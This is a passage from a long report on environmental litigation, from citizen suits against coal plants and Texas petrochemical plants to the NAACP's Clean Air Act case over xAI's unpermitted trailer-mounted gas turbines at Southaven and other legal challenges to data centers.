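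The Calvert Cliffs ruling probably changed permanently how the government licensed reactors, and legal challenges probably made reactors somewhat slower and more expensive to build. Weak demand and high costs caused most of the nuclear industry's decline.

### Coal and the Beyond Coal campaign

The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign deliberately targeted the whole coal power industry. In the 2000s the club challenged permits for new coal plants across the country, and utilities dropped most of the plants they had proposed, although the recession and cheap gas also discouraged them. In 2011 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, pledged $50 million through his foundation, and the campaign turned to plants that were already running. A Sierra Club fact sheet from 2015 records a further $30 million and a new target of securing commitments by 2017 to replace half the country's coal plants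 with clean energy by 2025.

Coal supplied 42% of American electricity in 2011 and about 25% in 2019, according to *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?* (Storrow, 2019). The drop coincided with the Beyond Coal campaign, but also with the fracking boom, which made natural gas cheap.

The economists Harrison Fell and Daniel Kaffine estimated how much coal plants would have run in 2008 if gas prices and wind power had already been at their 2013 levels. They found that the plants would have run about as much as they actually did in 2013. Fell told NC State University (2018) that the change was "driven largely by capitalism", not by the environmental rules that critics called a war on coal.

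Their study measured how much plants ran, not whether they closed. *Kicking Ash* (Drake and York, 2021) examined closures between 2008 and 2016, using a method like that of medical survival studies to estimate how much each pressure shortened a generating unit's life. It found that Beyond Coal cut the expected life of a unit it targeted by 24.4 months on average, more than any other factor did for the units it affected. Federal regulation had a larger total effect because it reached more units. In The Conversation, Drake and York estimated that one rule, on soot and smog that drift across state lines, shortened the lives of the units it affected by a combined 1,170 years.

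The level of gas prices did not speed up closures in their model, but steadier gas prices did. This can fit with Fell and Kaffine's result, because cheap gas may leave a coal plant idle for much of the year, while the decision to close it permanently depends more on whether the owner expects gas to stay cheap and whether an expensive pollution control is due.

The estimate for Beyond Coal has two weaknesses as evidence about lawsuits. First, the campaign chose its targets, and if it chose plants whose owners were already considering closing them, some of the 24 months would have been lost anyway. A model can adjust for a plant's age and size but not for its managers' private views. Second, the campaign, which had received more than $174 million from Bloomberg's foundation by 2021, combined lawsuits with lobbying, local organizing and testimony at state utility commissions, and the estimate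 measures their combined effect.

Closing a unit didn't remove all of its pollution, either. Drake and York estimate that other coal plants replaced 40% of the electricity that the closed units had produced. Even so, the closures cut carbon dioxide emissions by 104 million to 178 million metric tons a year. Coal plants had plenty of spare capacity in this period. An AI company that lost one data center could also shift some work to its others, but how much would depend on its spare capacity.

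Lawsuits also led to some of the rules that closed coal plants. The EPA limited mercury from power plants after a court ruled against a weaker approach and a consent decree gave the agency a deadline. Suing a regulator over a missing rule is less visible than suing a polluter, but the resulting rule covers every plant of the same kind.

### Exxon and Formosa in Texas

Two citizen suits against petrochemical plants in Texas ended in record payments. In 2010 Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil over its complex at Baytown, east of Houston. According to KWBU (2025), the case covered more than 16,000 Clean Air Act violations over eight years, which released more than 10 million pounds of pollution. Eight years is fewer than 3,000 days, so the count must include several violations on the same day. That precedent is encouraging for the NAACP in Southaven if it can show that the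 turbines broke several separate limits.

The trial judge, David Hittner, set the penalty at $19.95 million. After an appeals court told him to look more closely at which violations the neighbors had standing to sue over, he cut it to $14.25 million in 2021, and Exxon appealed again. In December 2024 the full Fifth Circuit upheld the lower figure, though seven of its 17 judges would have upheld the original one, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on June 30, 2025, fifteen years after it began.

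The Sierra Club calls this the largest penalty a court has ever imposed in a Clean Air Act citizen suit. It comes to at most $1.43 per pound of pollution, and to less than four hours of Exxon's profit in 2024, when the company earned about $34 billion. As with xAI, penalties alone are unlikely to deter a company that earns so much.

Harris County, where the complex stands, backed the plaintiffs, according to *Harris County Attorney Menefee Responds to Supreme Court Decision Rejecting ExxonMobil Appeal* (Harris County Attorney's Office, 2025). The outcome matters beyond Baytown because Exxon had asked the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi as well as Texas, for a stricter test of standing that would have made cases like the NAACP's harder to bring. On the day it rejected Exxon's appeal, the Supreme Court also turned down a request to narrow citizen suits under the Clean Water Act. The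 law firm Crowell & Moring expects the two refusals to leave room for more suits as federal enforcement becomes more selective.

The Formosa case took much less time. Diane Wilson, a retired shrimper, and a local group called San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper sued the company on July 31, 2017, over plastic pellets from its plant at Point Comfort, on the Gulf Coast. Texas had already fined Formosa $121,875 for six violations, and the company argued that this made the suit unnecessary. Judge Kenneth Hoyt disagreed after a four-day trial in March 2019. According to The Texas Tribune's *Federal judge rules against Formosa Plastics in pollution case* (2019), he called Formosa "a serial offender", found it had broken the law on 1,149 days, and said the small fine merely showed that the state had trouble making it comply, or could not. The company had never reported any discharge of floating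 plastic.

Formosa settled that October for $50 million, about 400 times the state's fine. Texas RioGrande Legal Aid's *Formosa Plastics Agrees to Pay $50 Million Settlement for Polluting Texas Waterways* (2019) calls it the largest settlement ever in a Clean Water Act suit by private individuals. The nonprofit, which gives poor clients free legal help, represented the plaintiffs. The money went into a trust over five years to clean up pollution, restore habitat and teach the public about the environment on that stretch of coast (The Texas Tribune, 2019).

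The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Final consent decree* (2019) also committed Formosa to discharging no plastic. An independent monitor checks compliance, the plaintiffs can object to the engineer's plans, and Formosa must pay a set amount for each later discharge. That amount started at $10,000 and rises each year to more than $54,000, according to Texas RioGrande Legal Aid's *Federal Judge Signs Off on Formosa's Record-Setting Environmental Settlement*.

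Activists tried to get the same result at other sites. In the Louisiana Bucket Brigade's *Formosa plastics settlement in Texas is “a big warning to Louisiana”*, groups fighting Formosa's planned complex in St. James Parish demanded the same zero-discharge standard there, while still hoping to stop the project. But a consent decree binds only the parties that signed it. Other companies might learn what a judge would accept, and other plaintiffs might copy the terms, though each plaintiff would have to win its own case.

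A court's interpretation of a statute has wider effects than a settlement. Coplan's *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* describes four citizen suits that changed how courts apply the Clean Water Act, including to polluters that were not defendants in those suits.

### Studies of citizen suits

Famous cases like these are a poor guide to what citizen suits usually achieve. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021), in *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*, collected Justice Department records of environmental cases from 2001 to 2016. Most challenged a federal government rule or decision. Only about 18% were suits by outside groups against a polluter.

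Under the Clean Water Act, the records listed 170 citizen suits against private companies and other non-federal polluters, compared with about 10,500 state and federal enforcement actions. The figure of 170 is almost certainly too low, because the department doesn't carefully track cases it takes no part in, and the researchers found 784 by searching Westlaw, a legal database. Even by that count, governments brought more than ten times as many actions as private groups did.

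Clean Air Act suits against polluters are even rarer. The same search found 148 in 16 years, or about nine a year nationwide. Clean Water Act suits may be more common partly because permit holders must report their own discharges, so plaintiffs can often use a company's reports to prove a violation. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun estimate that plaintiffs bring about six environmental justice suits a year, though they say it was not always clear which cases to count.

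California and Washington accounted for 40% of the suits against polluters in the Westlaw sample, and a handful of organizations filed most of them. Texas and Louisiana have far more industry than Washington but had few suits. The researchers conclude that citizen suits mostly add enforcement where it is already strong, and may push polluting projects toward states where it is weak. The second claim is plausible but untested, because their data cover where people sued and not where companies built. In *No Accounting for Accountability* (2022), Reddy, a lawyer in private practice, welcomed the study as evidence in a debate that had very little.

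An earlier study of two other laws, NEPA and the Endangered Species Act, reached a similar conclusion. *Reevaluating Environmental Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2020) found little evidence that suits against the government make up for a lax or hostile administration, because groups lack the money to bring enough of them.

Counting lawsuits misses disputes that end before anyone sues. Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, therefore used the notices that plaintiffs must send before suing under the Clean Water Act. He checked 2,907 notices from roughly 2003 to 2012 against court records and found that 1,108 (38%) led to a case. He thinks many of the others ended in private settlements, but the EPA's database does not record how they ended.

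Gardner found that organizations that sue repeatedly sent most of the letters. These groups avoided conservative courts and were most likely to follow a letter with a lawsuit where the EPA had already imposed penalties. Neither factor visibly affected the decisions of people who sent only one letter. These one-time plaintiffs sued after about 32% of their letters, compared with up to 56% for the groups, but they won or settled about 70% of the cases they filed, compared with about 50% for the groups. Perhaps people with one grievance sue only when the violation is obvious.

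These patterns would predict no lawsuit in Southaven, because Mississippi has a conservative appeals court, the EPA had not penalized xAI, and the claim fell under the Clean Air Act. National attention to xAI may explain the lawsuit, and a similar plant owned by a little-known company might not be sued.

Langpap and Shimshack (2010), in *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, studied how regulators respond when private groups sue. To separate the effect of lawsuits from the fact that dirty plants attract both lawsuits and inspectors, they used differences between courts that affect how likely people are to sue but should not affect the regulator directly. Where private suits increased, regulators inspected more but punished less. A citizen suit may therefore add fewer penalties than it seems to, because the government would have imposed some of them itself.

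That finding comes from 54 cases against public sewage treatment plants. Regulators may be more or less willing to leave a city's sewage plant to private plaintiffs than they are a large employer's factory. Together with the counts by Adelman and Reilly-Diakun and by Gardner, the study shows who sues, where, and how regulators react, but none of this work measures whether the air or water got cleaner.

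### What the successful campaigns had in common

The plaintiffs who won all showed that the defendant had plainly neglected a specific duty. The AEC had postponed applying a law that was already in force, Exxon had exceeded its permit limits, and Formosa had released pellets that its permit did not allow. None of these plaintiffs had to prove that anyone meant to harm them, a requirement that defeated the residents of Houston and Camden.

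The plaintiffs who sued Formosa and Exxon could also prove the violations cheaply, or at least without the defendant's cooperation. Volunteers collected Formosa's pellets from the shore and the water, and Exxon had to report many of its releases to the state. Southaven's plaintiffs can easily prove that a permit is missing, but they lack continuous readings of what the turbines emit.

Most of these plaintiffs had lawyers who could afford to keep litigating. The Exxon case outlasted three presidencies, and a billionaire funded Beyond Coal. The Formosa case is a partial exception, because a legal aid office with a persistent client won it in just over two years.

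Those conditions were enough to win a case but not to change an industry. The wider changes came through national agencies whose rules covered every plant, as with Calvert Cliffs and the mercury limits. Data centers need no federal license, so no single ruling could delay all of them. The closest equivalent would be a ruling on whether a gas turbine on a trailer needs a permit. A Fifth Circuit decision on that question would bind federal trial judges in Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas and could influence others, but it would not affect developers that use grid power or get their permits.

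Economics also mattered. Utilities could replace coal with increasingly cheap gas, and could cancel reactors because their customers were using less power than forecast. Lawsuits and campaigns made them do so sooner. In the early 1970s, when utilities still expected demand to soar, they responded to Calvert Cliffs by doing the extra paperwork and ordering more reactors. AI companies are in that position now, since they want more compute than they can get and have no substitute for it.

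## The xAI turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's xAI is one of the companies that want compute sooner than the electricity grid can power it. In 2024 it opened its first large data center, Colossus 1, in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis, near the historically Black neighborhood of Boxtown. It ran gas turbines there to make up for the missing grid power.

The county health department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, said it did not regulate mobile turbines that stayed for less than a year. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the NAACP, sent xAI a notice of intent to sue. The law center alleged that the company had run at least 35 turbines without permits, a figure that Bot Mutiny repeats in its coverage of the later case.

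In July the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with an annual limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides. The company had applied months before the lawsuit was threatened, so the threat did not produce the permit, though it may have hurried the removal of the other turbines. The NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, an environmental justice group, appealed the permit to the county's air pollution board. In December the board voted 6-1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, with nothing left to decide, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous online timeline of the dispute. The permitted turbines were still there, and thermal footage from late January in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* shows some of them running.

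The Memphis dispute ended with fewer turbines and a legal limit on emissions from the rest, without the NAACP having to sue. By then xAI was building a second data center, Colossus 2, and had put that site's power plant under a different regulator.

### A power plant on trailers

In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, acquired land in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from Colossus 2. The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

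The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) exempted xAI's trailer-mounted turbines from permits in a letter dated July 29, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025). MDEQ understood that xAI would use them only while it built a separate permanent plant on the same land. The first three turbines arrived on August 1.

xAI's consultants kept the agency informed by email, and the NAACP quotes those messages in its complaint. In mid-August the plan was for 16 turbines. By September 10 it was 18, and on December 11 the consultants told the agency that nine more would arrive within a week. The resulting 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts, enough for about 400,000 homes.

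After that, outsiders had trouble establishing how many turbines there were. When the NAACP asked for an injunction in May 2026, it relied on a satellite photo from mid-April that showed 33. MDEQ then told reporters there were 46, according to Our Tupelo's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits*. Court filings in June gave the number as 57, according to Bot Mutiny, and the state's order in July listed 69.

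| Date | Turbines at Southaven | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | 3 | The state had exempted the turbines three days earlier |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | The NAACP's lawyers had the site photographed from the air |
| January 15, 2026 | 27 | The EPA revised its turbine standards |
| February 13, 2026 | 27 | The NAACP sent its notice of intent to sue |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | The NAACP sued |
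| May 2026 | 46 | The NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction |
| June 2026 | 57 | The Justice Department moved to end the case |
| July 2026 | 69 | The state barred xAI from adding more |

The NAACP filed its complaint 60 days after the notice, the earliest date the law allows for most of its claims. During the waiting period, xAI brought in six more turbines, among the largest on the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center points out that those six would have counted as a major source of pollution on their own.

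Meanwhile the company followed the normal procedure for its permanent plant. MZX Tech applied for a permit in August 2025 and got one in March 2026 for 41 turbines that can generate 1.2 gigawatts. Rozier reports in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven* that the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed the permit to the state in April.

### Whether a turbine on a trailer is mobile

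The case depends mostly on a definition. Federal courts can enforce Mississippi's state air plan because the EPA approved it. Under the plan, anyone who builds a new stationary source of the main air pollutants, however small, needs a construction permit unless the source fits one of 15 exemptions. These cover such things as recreational heaters, equipment for cooking food in shops, and "mobile sources". None of them covers equipment merely because it is temporary.

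MDEQ had called the turbines mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each was to leave within 12 months. The time limit resembles one in the federal rules for nonroad engines, a category meant for machines such as bulldozers and portable generators. A movable engine can qualify as nonroad if it stays at a site for less than a year, and nonroad engines do not need the permits that stationary sources do. MDEQ told Mississippi Today that federal requirements for mobile turbines did not apply to temporary ones.

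The NAACP's lawyers answer that large turbines cannot count as nonroad engines under the Clean Air Act. The Act excludes from that category any engine subject to the EPA's performance standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover turbines that burn fuel at a rate of at least 10 million British thermal units an hour, and each of the 27 turbines in the complaint exceeds that rate. In the standards, a turbine is stationary if it is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function". The EPA added that such a turbine may "be mounted on a vehicle for portability". xAI's turbines generate power only when parked.

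Patrick Anderson, a lawyer for the NAACP, told Rozier that the Clean Air Act makes some exceptions for mobile turbines, but that these usually apply to something like a backup diesel engine that a car could tow. The plaintiffs say the Southaven turbines each weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

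The NAACP also argues that xAI built the site for long-term use. Workers laid concrete pads under the turbines, though gravel would have been cheaper, and installed at least ten transformers. This evidence is weaker, because xAI always said it would build a permanent plant on the same land and might have wanted the pads and transformers for that. The NAACP doesn't need this evidence, since a turbine can be stationary under the EPA's definition even if it will be removed next month.

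#### The EPA's January 2026 rule

On January 15, 2026, the EPA issued revised performance standards for turbines. The anonymous timeline describes the rule as closing a "nonroad engine" loophole, which suggests that xAI's reading of the law was defensible until then. The Southern Environmental Law Center says the rule confirms that large turbines need construction and air permits, which implies that xAI was breaking the law from the start.

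The law center has the better argument, because the definition that allows for a turbine on a vehicle comes from standards that were already in force when xAI brought in its first trailers. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* also reports that the EPA has long required permits for such plants. Even so, a company with a letter from its state regulator could plausibly say in 2025 that it had been careful. That claim became much harder to make after January 15. Floodlight's thermal footage shows 15 unpermitted turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks after the rule came out, and xAI then added 42 more.

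#### The ruling of October 30

xAI asked Judge Debra Brown to dismiss the case, partly because the turbines were mobile. In its last brief on the question, which MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) summarizes, it accused the NAACP of interfering with decisions that Congress had given to regulators.

Brown refused to dismiss the lawsuit on October 30. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, she accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but held that the view did not bind the court. She looked to the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, under which the plant is not a mobile source. She also rejected xAI's constitutional objections to citizen suits.

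A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, so the NAACP still has to prove what xAI installed, when, and how much the equipment could emit. But whether a turbine on a parked trailer is a mobile source is mostly a question of law, and Brown is unlikely to answer it differently later. Since the state's plan also has no exemption for temporary equipment, xAI seems to have little left to argue about the state construction permit.

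The company has more grounds to contest the claim that it needed a major-source permit, because it can dispute whether the turbines count as one plant and how much that plant could emit. Another claim concerns formaldehyde, which causes cancer. A plant that could emit 10 tons of it a year is a major source of hazardous pollutants, and the operator must get its pollution controls approved before building. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit 19 tons a year.

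The ruling binds only the parties, and other states' air plans have their own exemptions. But the federal definition of a stationary turbine applies nationwide, so opponents can now cite a federal judge's reasoning against developers elsewhere who argue that turbines on trailers aren't stationary.

### How much the turbines pollute

Most of the emissions figures in the case are for "potential to emit", meaning what the turbines would release if they ran at full power all year. The NAACP's engineer calculated these from the type and number of machines. Potential nitrogen oxide emissions were about 1,733 tons a year for 27 turbines and 2,508 tons for 33. Each of the six added turbines could emit about 129 tons, roughly twice the average of the first 27, because the company had added large machines without equipment to remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The 33 turbines could also emit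 236 tons of fine particles, 837 tons of carbon monoxide and 25 tons of formaldehyde a year.

By November the allegation had grown to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. These figures probably cover all 69 turbines.

The NAACP calls the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the 11 counties around Memphis, comparing what xAI's turbines could emit with the 743 tons the next largest source actually emitted. The claim also holds for actual emissions. Qiang and colleagues estimated that the turbines emitted about 216 kg an hour between April and July 2026, or about 2,100 tons a year at that rate.

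That estimate is also close to the NAACP's figure for 33 turbines, as expected if more than 33 ran part of the time. The satellite estimate from Gauld and colleagues, 870 kg an hour, is harder to reconcile with the others. It comes to about 8,400 tons a year, more than the plaintiffs say all 69 turbines could produce at full power. Either Gauld and colleagues' correction was too large for this site, or the turbines pollute much more than their specifications suggest. A permit would have required monitoring that could settle the question.

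xAI's permanent plant gives a measure of what the missing permits cost the neighbors. With its controls, it should emit at most about 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. The 27 temporary turbines could emit four times as much from less than half the capacity. Per megawatt, that is about ten times the pollution.

#### xAI's answer on air quality

xAI says the temporary turbines have not harmed the area's air and will not. In the October brief that Bot Mutiny describes, the company points out that the Southaven and Memphis area officially meets the federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It adds that monitoring data and expert modeling show no violations from the turbines.

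The NAACP replies that air monitors in both Memphis and DeSoto County, where Southaven is, have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. Both sides' claims can be true, because regulators decide the official designation only from time to time, and readings above the limit don't automatically change it. The NAACP also says that high-ozone days in DeSoto County have been increasing since 2019, six years before the turbines arrived, so xAI did not start the trend. But the turbines added nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, to an area where ozone was already too high.

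The official status for nitrogen dioxide is weak support for xAI, since there is no regulatory monitor for that gas nearby. The company's own modeling is more informative. It found that even the permanent plant would raise pollution above "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers away. Regulators use these levels to decide which projects need closer study, and exceeding one is not a violation. But the NAACP can reasonably ask how a plant with several times the emissions could have less effect.

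The turbines' effect on air quality matters for the injunction, because the NAACP must show irreparable harm, but it doesn't determine whether xAI broke the permit rules. An applicant has to model a plant's effect on the air before building it. xAI is now offering such modeling to a court, more than a year after it started the turbines.

### The wait for an injunction

The NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction on May 6, and also asked the court to excuse it from posting a bond.

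Much of the delay since then came from the Justice Department's attempt to end the case. In August, Brown told the parties by phone that she intended to refuse the department's request. Before she put this in writing, the department appealed and asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the case, which was expected to have an injunction hearing in October. The appeals court declined, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). Brown issued her written refusal on October 19, and the department filed a new claim against the NAACP four days later.

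As of early November, six months after the NAACP asked for emergency help, Brown had not ruled on the injunction, and neither she nor xAI had announced next steps. xAI could ask to appeal the October 30 ruling before trial.

The delay has favored xAI. In mid-October the company said it had shut down and removed "nearly a dozen" turbines, which left almost 60 on the site. The NAACP had first asked the judge to stop 33. Each turbine that xAI removes on schedule also makes an injunction less useful to the neighbors and less disruptive to the company.

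### The state's retirement schedule

The schedule comes from the agreement the company signed with the state in July. Each of the 69 turbines has a retirement date, the first as early as August 2026. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality order bars MZX Tech from adding temporary turbines after July 15, 2026. The company must report every two weeks on which turbines it has shut down, and it must test the emissions of the 14 smallest. These already have the best controls, so the tests will provide the least information about the turbines that worry neighbors most.

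xAI cites the order in court as proof that the turbines are "truly temporary". The order itself makes that harder to believe, because it lets 13 of them stay past the exemption's 12-month limit. Three can run for up to five extra months, according to News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. In Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, the reason for the extension is that the permanent turbines were late. The company had therefore outgrown even the exemption that the state had given it.

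The agency has not changed its reading of the law. In the order, it calls the turbines "mobile" and makes their removal a condition of the 2025 letter. In late October, shortly before Brown rejected that reading, the agency still maintained that the turbines complied with state rules.

### The noise case

Some neighbors have sued over the plant's noise, which the Clean Air Act doesn't cover. Their proposed class action, *Haley v. X.AI*, is in federal court in Mississippi, and they hope to represent more than 10,000 people.

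In July 2026 xAI and its parent company SpaceX asked the court to throw out several claims in the power plant noise suit. They said these claims rested on "flawed legal theories" and did not justify letting the plaintiffs demand documents, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. Because the companies challenged only some of the claims, part of the suit would probably go ahead even if they won.

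The residents need a judge to certify them as a class, which requires the judge to agree that their complaints are similar enough to decide together. The companies can argue that the complaints differ too much, because a household half a mile from the turbines hears far more noise than one five miles away. If the judge refuses, each family would have to sue separately, and few could afford to.

xAI could have to pay more than in the pollution case. If a jury awarded $5,000 each to 10,000 people, the total would be $50 million, slightly more than the maximum penalty for one Clean Air Act violation lasting a year. The money would go to the residents instead of the Treasury. The dispute may also last longer, because the noise could continue after the trailers are removed. The 41 permanent turbines will run continuously on the same site, and their air permit covers emissions, not noise.

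### What the lawsuit changed on the ground

xAI planned or began several improvements at Southaven independently of the NAACP's suit. It had started fitting its smallest turbines with pollution controls by September 2025, five months before the NAACP's notice of intent to sue, and had applied for the permanent plant's permit before that. It had also told the state from the beginning that it would remove the trailers.

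The suit plainly didn't stop the plant from growing. xAI more than doubled the number of turbines in the five months after the notice.

The July order is the hardest development to attribute to a cause. It came three and a half months after the NAACP sued and included terms the state had not asked for in its 2025 letter, such as a ban on further turbines and regular reports. A regulator facing a lawsuit over its leniency had reason to look stricter, and xAI had reason to show a judge that the problem was ending. But the first turbines had arrived on August 1, 2025, so their 12-month exemption was about to expire when the state issued the order on July 30. xAI needed an extension that week with or without the lawsuit. Most likely, the expiring exemption forced a new agreement and the lawsuit made its terms stricter.

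xAI presented the removals as its own good conduct. In a blog post quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceXAI pats itself on the back for removing temporary turbines in Memphis*, the company wrote, "We care deeply about being good neighbors."

The suit's clearest result so far is the ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources. Before the ruling, the only official answer in Mississippi on whether they were was a two-paragraph letter. The case has also brought out information about the plant. MDEQ disclosed the number of turbines, 46, after the NAACP's court filing had drawn attention to the plant, and xAI had to explain to judges what the turbines were for.

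No court has issued an order that would make the air near the plant cleaner. The air could improve quickly if Brown grants the injunction, but the longer she takes to rule, the less difference an injunction would make. Even if the NAACP won completely, the permanent plant would remain, and it could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to xAI's permit application.

### The AI models at stake

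The turbines power Colossus 2, which xAI uses for Grok, including the version it sells to the US military. xAI says the Southaven facilities also support Claude and Gemini.

xAI has an incentive to name as many users as it can, because the judge will weigh the harm that a shutdown would do to the public. It did not explain whether the other companies train models there or only run them for customers, which would make a difference. A developer can often move the work of answering users to another data center, but interrupting a large training run can cost weeks. If the claim is accurate, an injunction would reach competitors of xAI that no one has accused of anything, and that presumably have other places to get compute.

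The lawsuit has not visibly delayed any of these models. xAI is planning a third data center, Colossus 3, even closer to the Southaven plant. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reports that SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell promised President Trump in March that xAI would build 1.2 gigawatts of its own power for Colossus 2 and do the same for every additional data center. It also reports that about 20 of the temporary turbines were already powering Colossus 2 before the state approved the permanent plant.

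## Other lawsuits against data centers, in the United States and abroad

The NAACP is suing xAI for running a power plant without a permit. Most other data center plaintiffs are challenging a permit, a rezoning or a study that officials have approved. They can act earlier than the NAACP did, because a judge can cancel an approval before construction begins. But officials can usually approve the project again, so a victory may not last.

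### Environmental review

The City of Imperial, California, which has about 22,000 residents, sued Imperial County in December 2025 over a 330-megawatt data center that Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing wants to build on county land in the middle of the city. City manager Dennis Morita told KPBS that the county was moving fast with little public input and that residents should have a voice. The Sierra Club also sued in May 2026, accusing the county of approving the project piece by piece, which could hide its total impact, according to KPBS's *Sierra Club sues Imperial County over approval of massive data center complex* (2026).

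Judge L. Brooks Anderholt accepted that argument in a draft ruling on August 31. According to a court filing by the Sierra Club and City of Imperial, he ordered a full environmental impact report on the whole project and barred the county from processing any of the project's permits outside that review. The company originally planned 132 natural gas generators but later told the court it would need only 20. The plaintiffs replied that the company made this promise only after they sued and that nothing bound it to keep its word. A public review can turn such a promise into a condition the county can enforce.

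The county did not join the company's objections to the draft. In September, Anderholt overturned the approval, ruling that officials had illegally shielded the project from review, as Suzuki reported. The plaintiffs won in nine months, before anyone broke ground at the site.

The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA), a nonprofit, has brought most of the review cases in Minnesota. It sued over projects in Hermantown, Pine Island, Lakeville and North Mankato in 2025, according to Business Law Today's *Emerging Data Center Litigation*, and challenged a fifth project, in Faribault. The results have been mixed.

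Archer Datacenters plans up to 500,000 square feet of buildings on 84 acres in Faribault, Minnesota, according to MPR News (2026). The city approved a short environmental worksheet in August 2025 and decided the project did not need a full environmental impact statement. The Minnesota Court of Appeals reversed that decision on June 8, 2026. Bench & Bar of Minnesota (2026), the state bar association's magazine, reports that the judges found too little evidence about noise and air pollution and no explanation of the greenhouse gas figures. They were "left to guess" how the city had concluded that the data center would not add to the effects of other development. The court also refused to let the city leave some of the analysis for later permits.

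Faribault can now either order the full study or postpone its decision until it has the missing information. Archer still doubts that a full study will be necessary and says it will continue toward a final design, according to CBS News' *Development of data center in Faribault slowed by Minnesota Court of Appeals*. The ruling may help the company, because the city could reach the same conclusion with better calculations, and that decision could be much harder to overturn.

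In Pine Island, Minnesota, Ryan Companies wants to build a $1 billion data center on 485 acres, with Google as the first tenant. The city had studied the project through an areawide review, a state procedure that examines the likely development of a whole district rather than a single building. The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA) asked the Goodhue County District Court (2026) to stop work while it challenged that review, and Judge Patrick Biren agreed on May 22. He found that the nonprofit was likely to win and refused to decide the case in the developer's favor without a trial. According to MCEA, the order covers both preparation and construction, which the developer had hoped to start in July.

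Ryan put the cost of the delay at about $5 million or more, according to ENR's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*. That is about half a percent of the project's price, and it excludes Google's losses from getting its computers later, which may well be larger. In August CNHI, a newspaper group, called the ruling more of a slowdown than a decisive blow.

The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA) lost its lawsuit over a large development in Lakeville on May 27, when a judge found that the city's environmental review complied with the law. By then the plan to put a data center there was inactive, according to MCEA's *Court Rules Environmental Review Adequate in Lakeville Development* (2026). MCEA dropped another suit because no project had materialized. Neither case left residents living beside a data center, but the lawsuits shouldn't be credited for that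 without knowing why the developers lost interest.

Cities and developers had signed nondisclosure agreements that kept early planning secret. A resident quoted by CNHI said that by the time people heard about the Hermantown project, "we were already a year behind." These review suits can partly make up for that secrecy, since the city has to publish its reasoning and take comments on it.

Federal review rarely applies to data centers on private land, but one in Nevada was planned for public land near Boulder City. The Bureau of Land Management had already studied a solar plant for the site and decided that the data center was "substantially the same" for the purposes of NEPA. *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) reports that an appeals board within the Interior Department suspended the authorization in September 2026, finding that the bureau had probably erred.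 Data centers and solar plants use very different amounts of power and water, so the bureau's position was hard to defend.

Plaintiffs elsewhere are testing how much a review must include. In Wisconsin, the Sierra Club is suing the state's Department of Natural Resources, a case Arnold & Porter cite as an example of claims that officials left out connected facilities such as power plants. In August 2026, a court paused the expansion of Massachusetts's largest data center, in Lowell. The dispute is over whether an earlier appeal involving the state's environmental agency should have been dismissed. The data center's owner, Markley, expects to win, according to GBH (2026), a Boston public broadcaster.

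### Zoning, public notice and open records

The biggest project that opponents have stopped in court so far is the Prince William Digital Gateway in northern Virginia. In December 2023, after a hearing that lasted more than a day, the county board rezoned roughly 2,000 acres next to the Manassas battlefield for data centers. A homeowners' association and other residents sued, and a trial judge voided the rezonings. In 2026 the Virginia Court of Appeals agreed that they were invalid. The county had advertised ordinances that the public could not yet inspect and had not allowed enough time for comment.

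The judges treated the notice rules as safeguards that officials must follow, even though a supporter of the project could fairly complain that nearly everyone in the county had heard about it. The defect also mattered politically, because the board that approved the project was about to leave office and the new chair had campaigned against data center expansion. If the ruling stands, the developers will have to persuade a different board. *Data Centers in Court*, a mid-2026 survey by the law firm WilmerHale, still described the case as on appeal, and the only state court left to hear it is the Supreme Court of Virginia.

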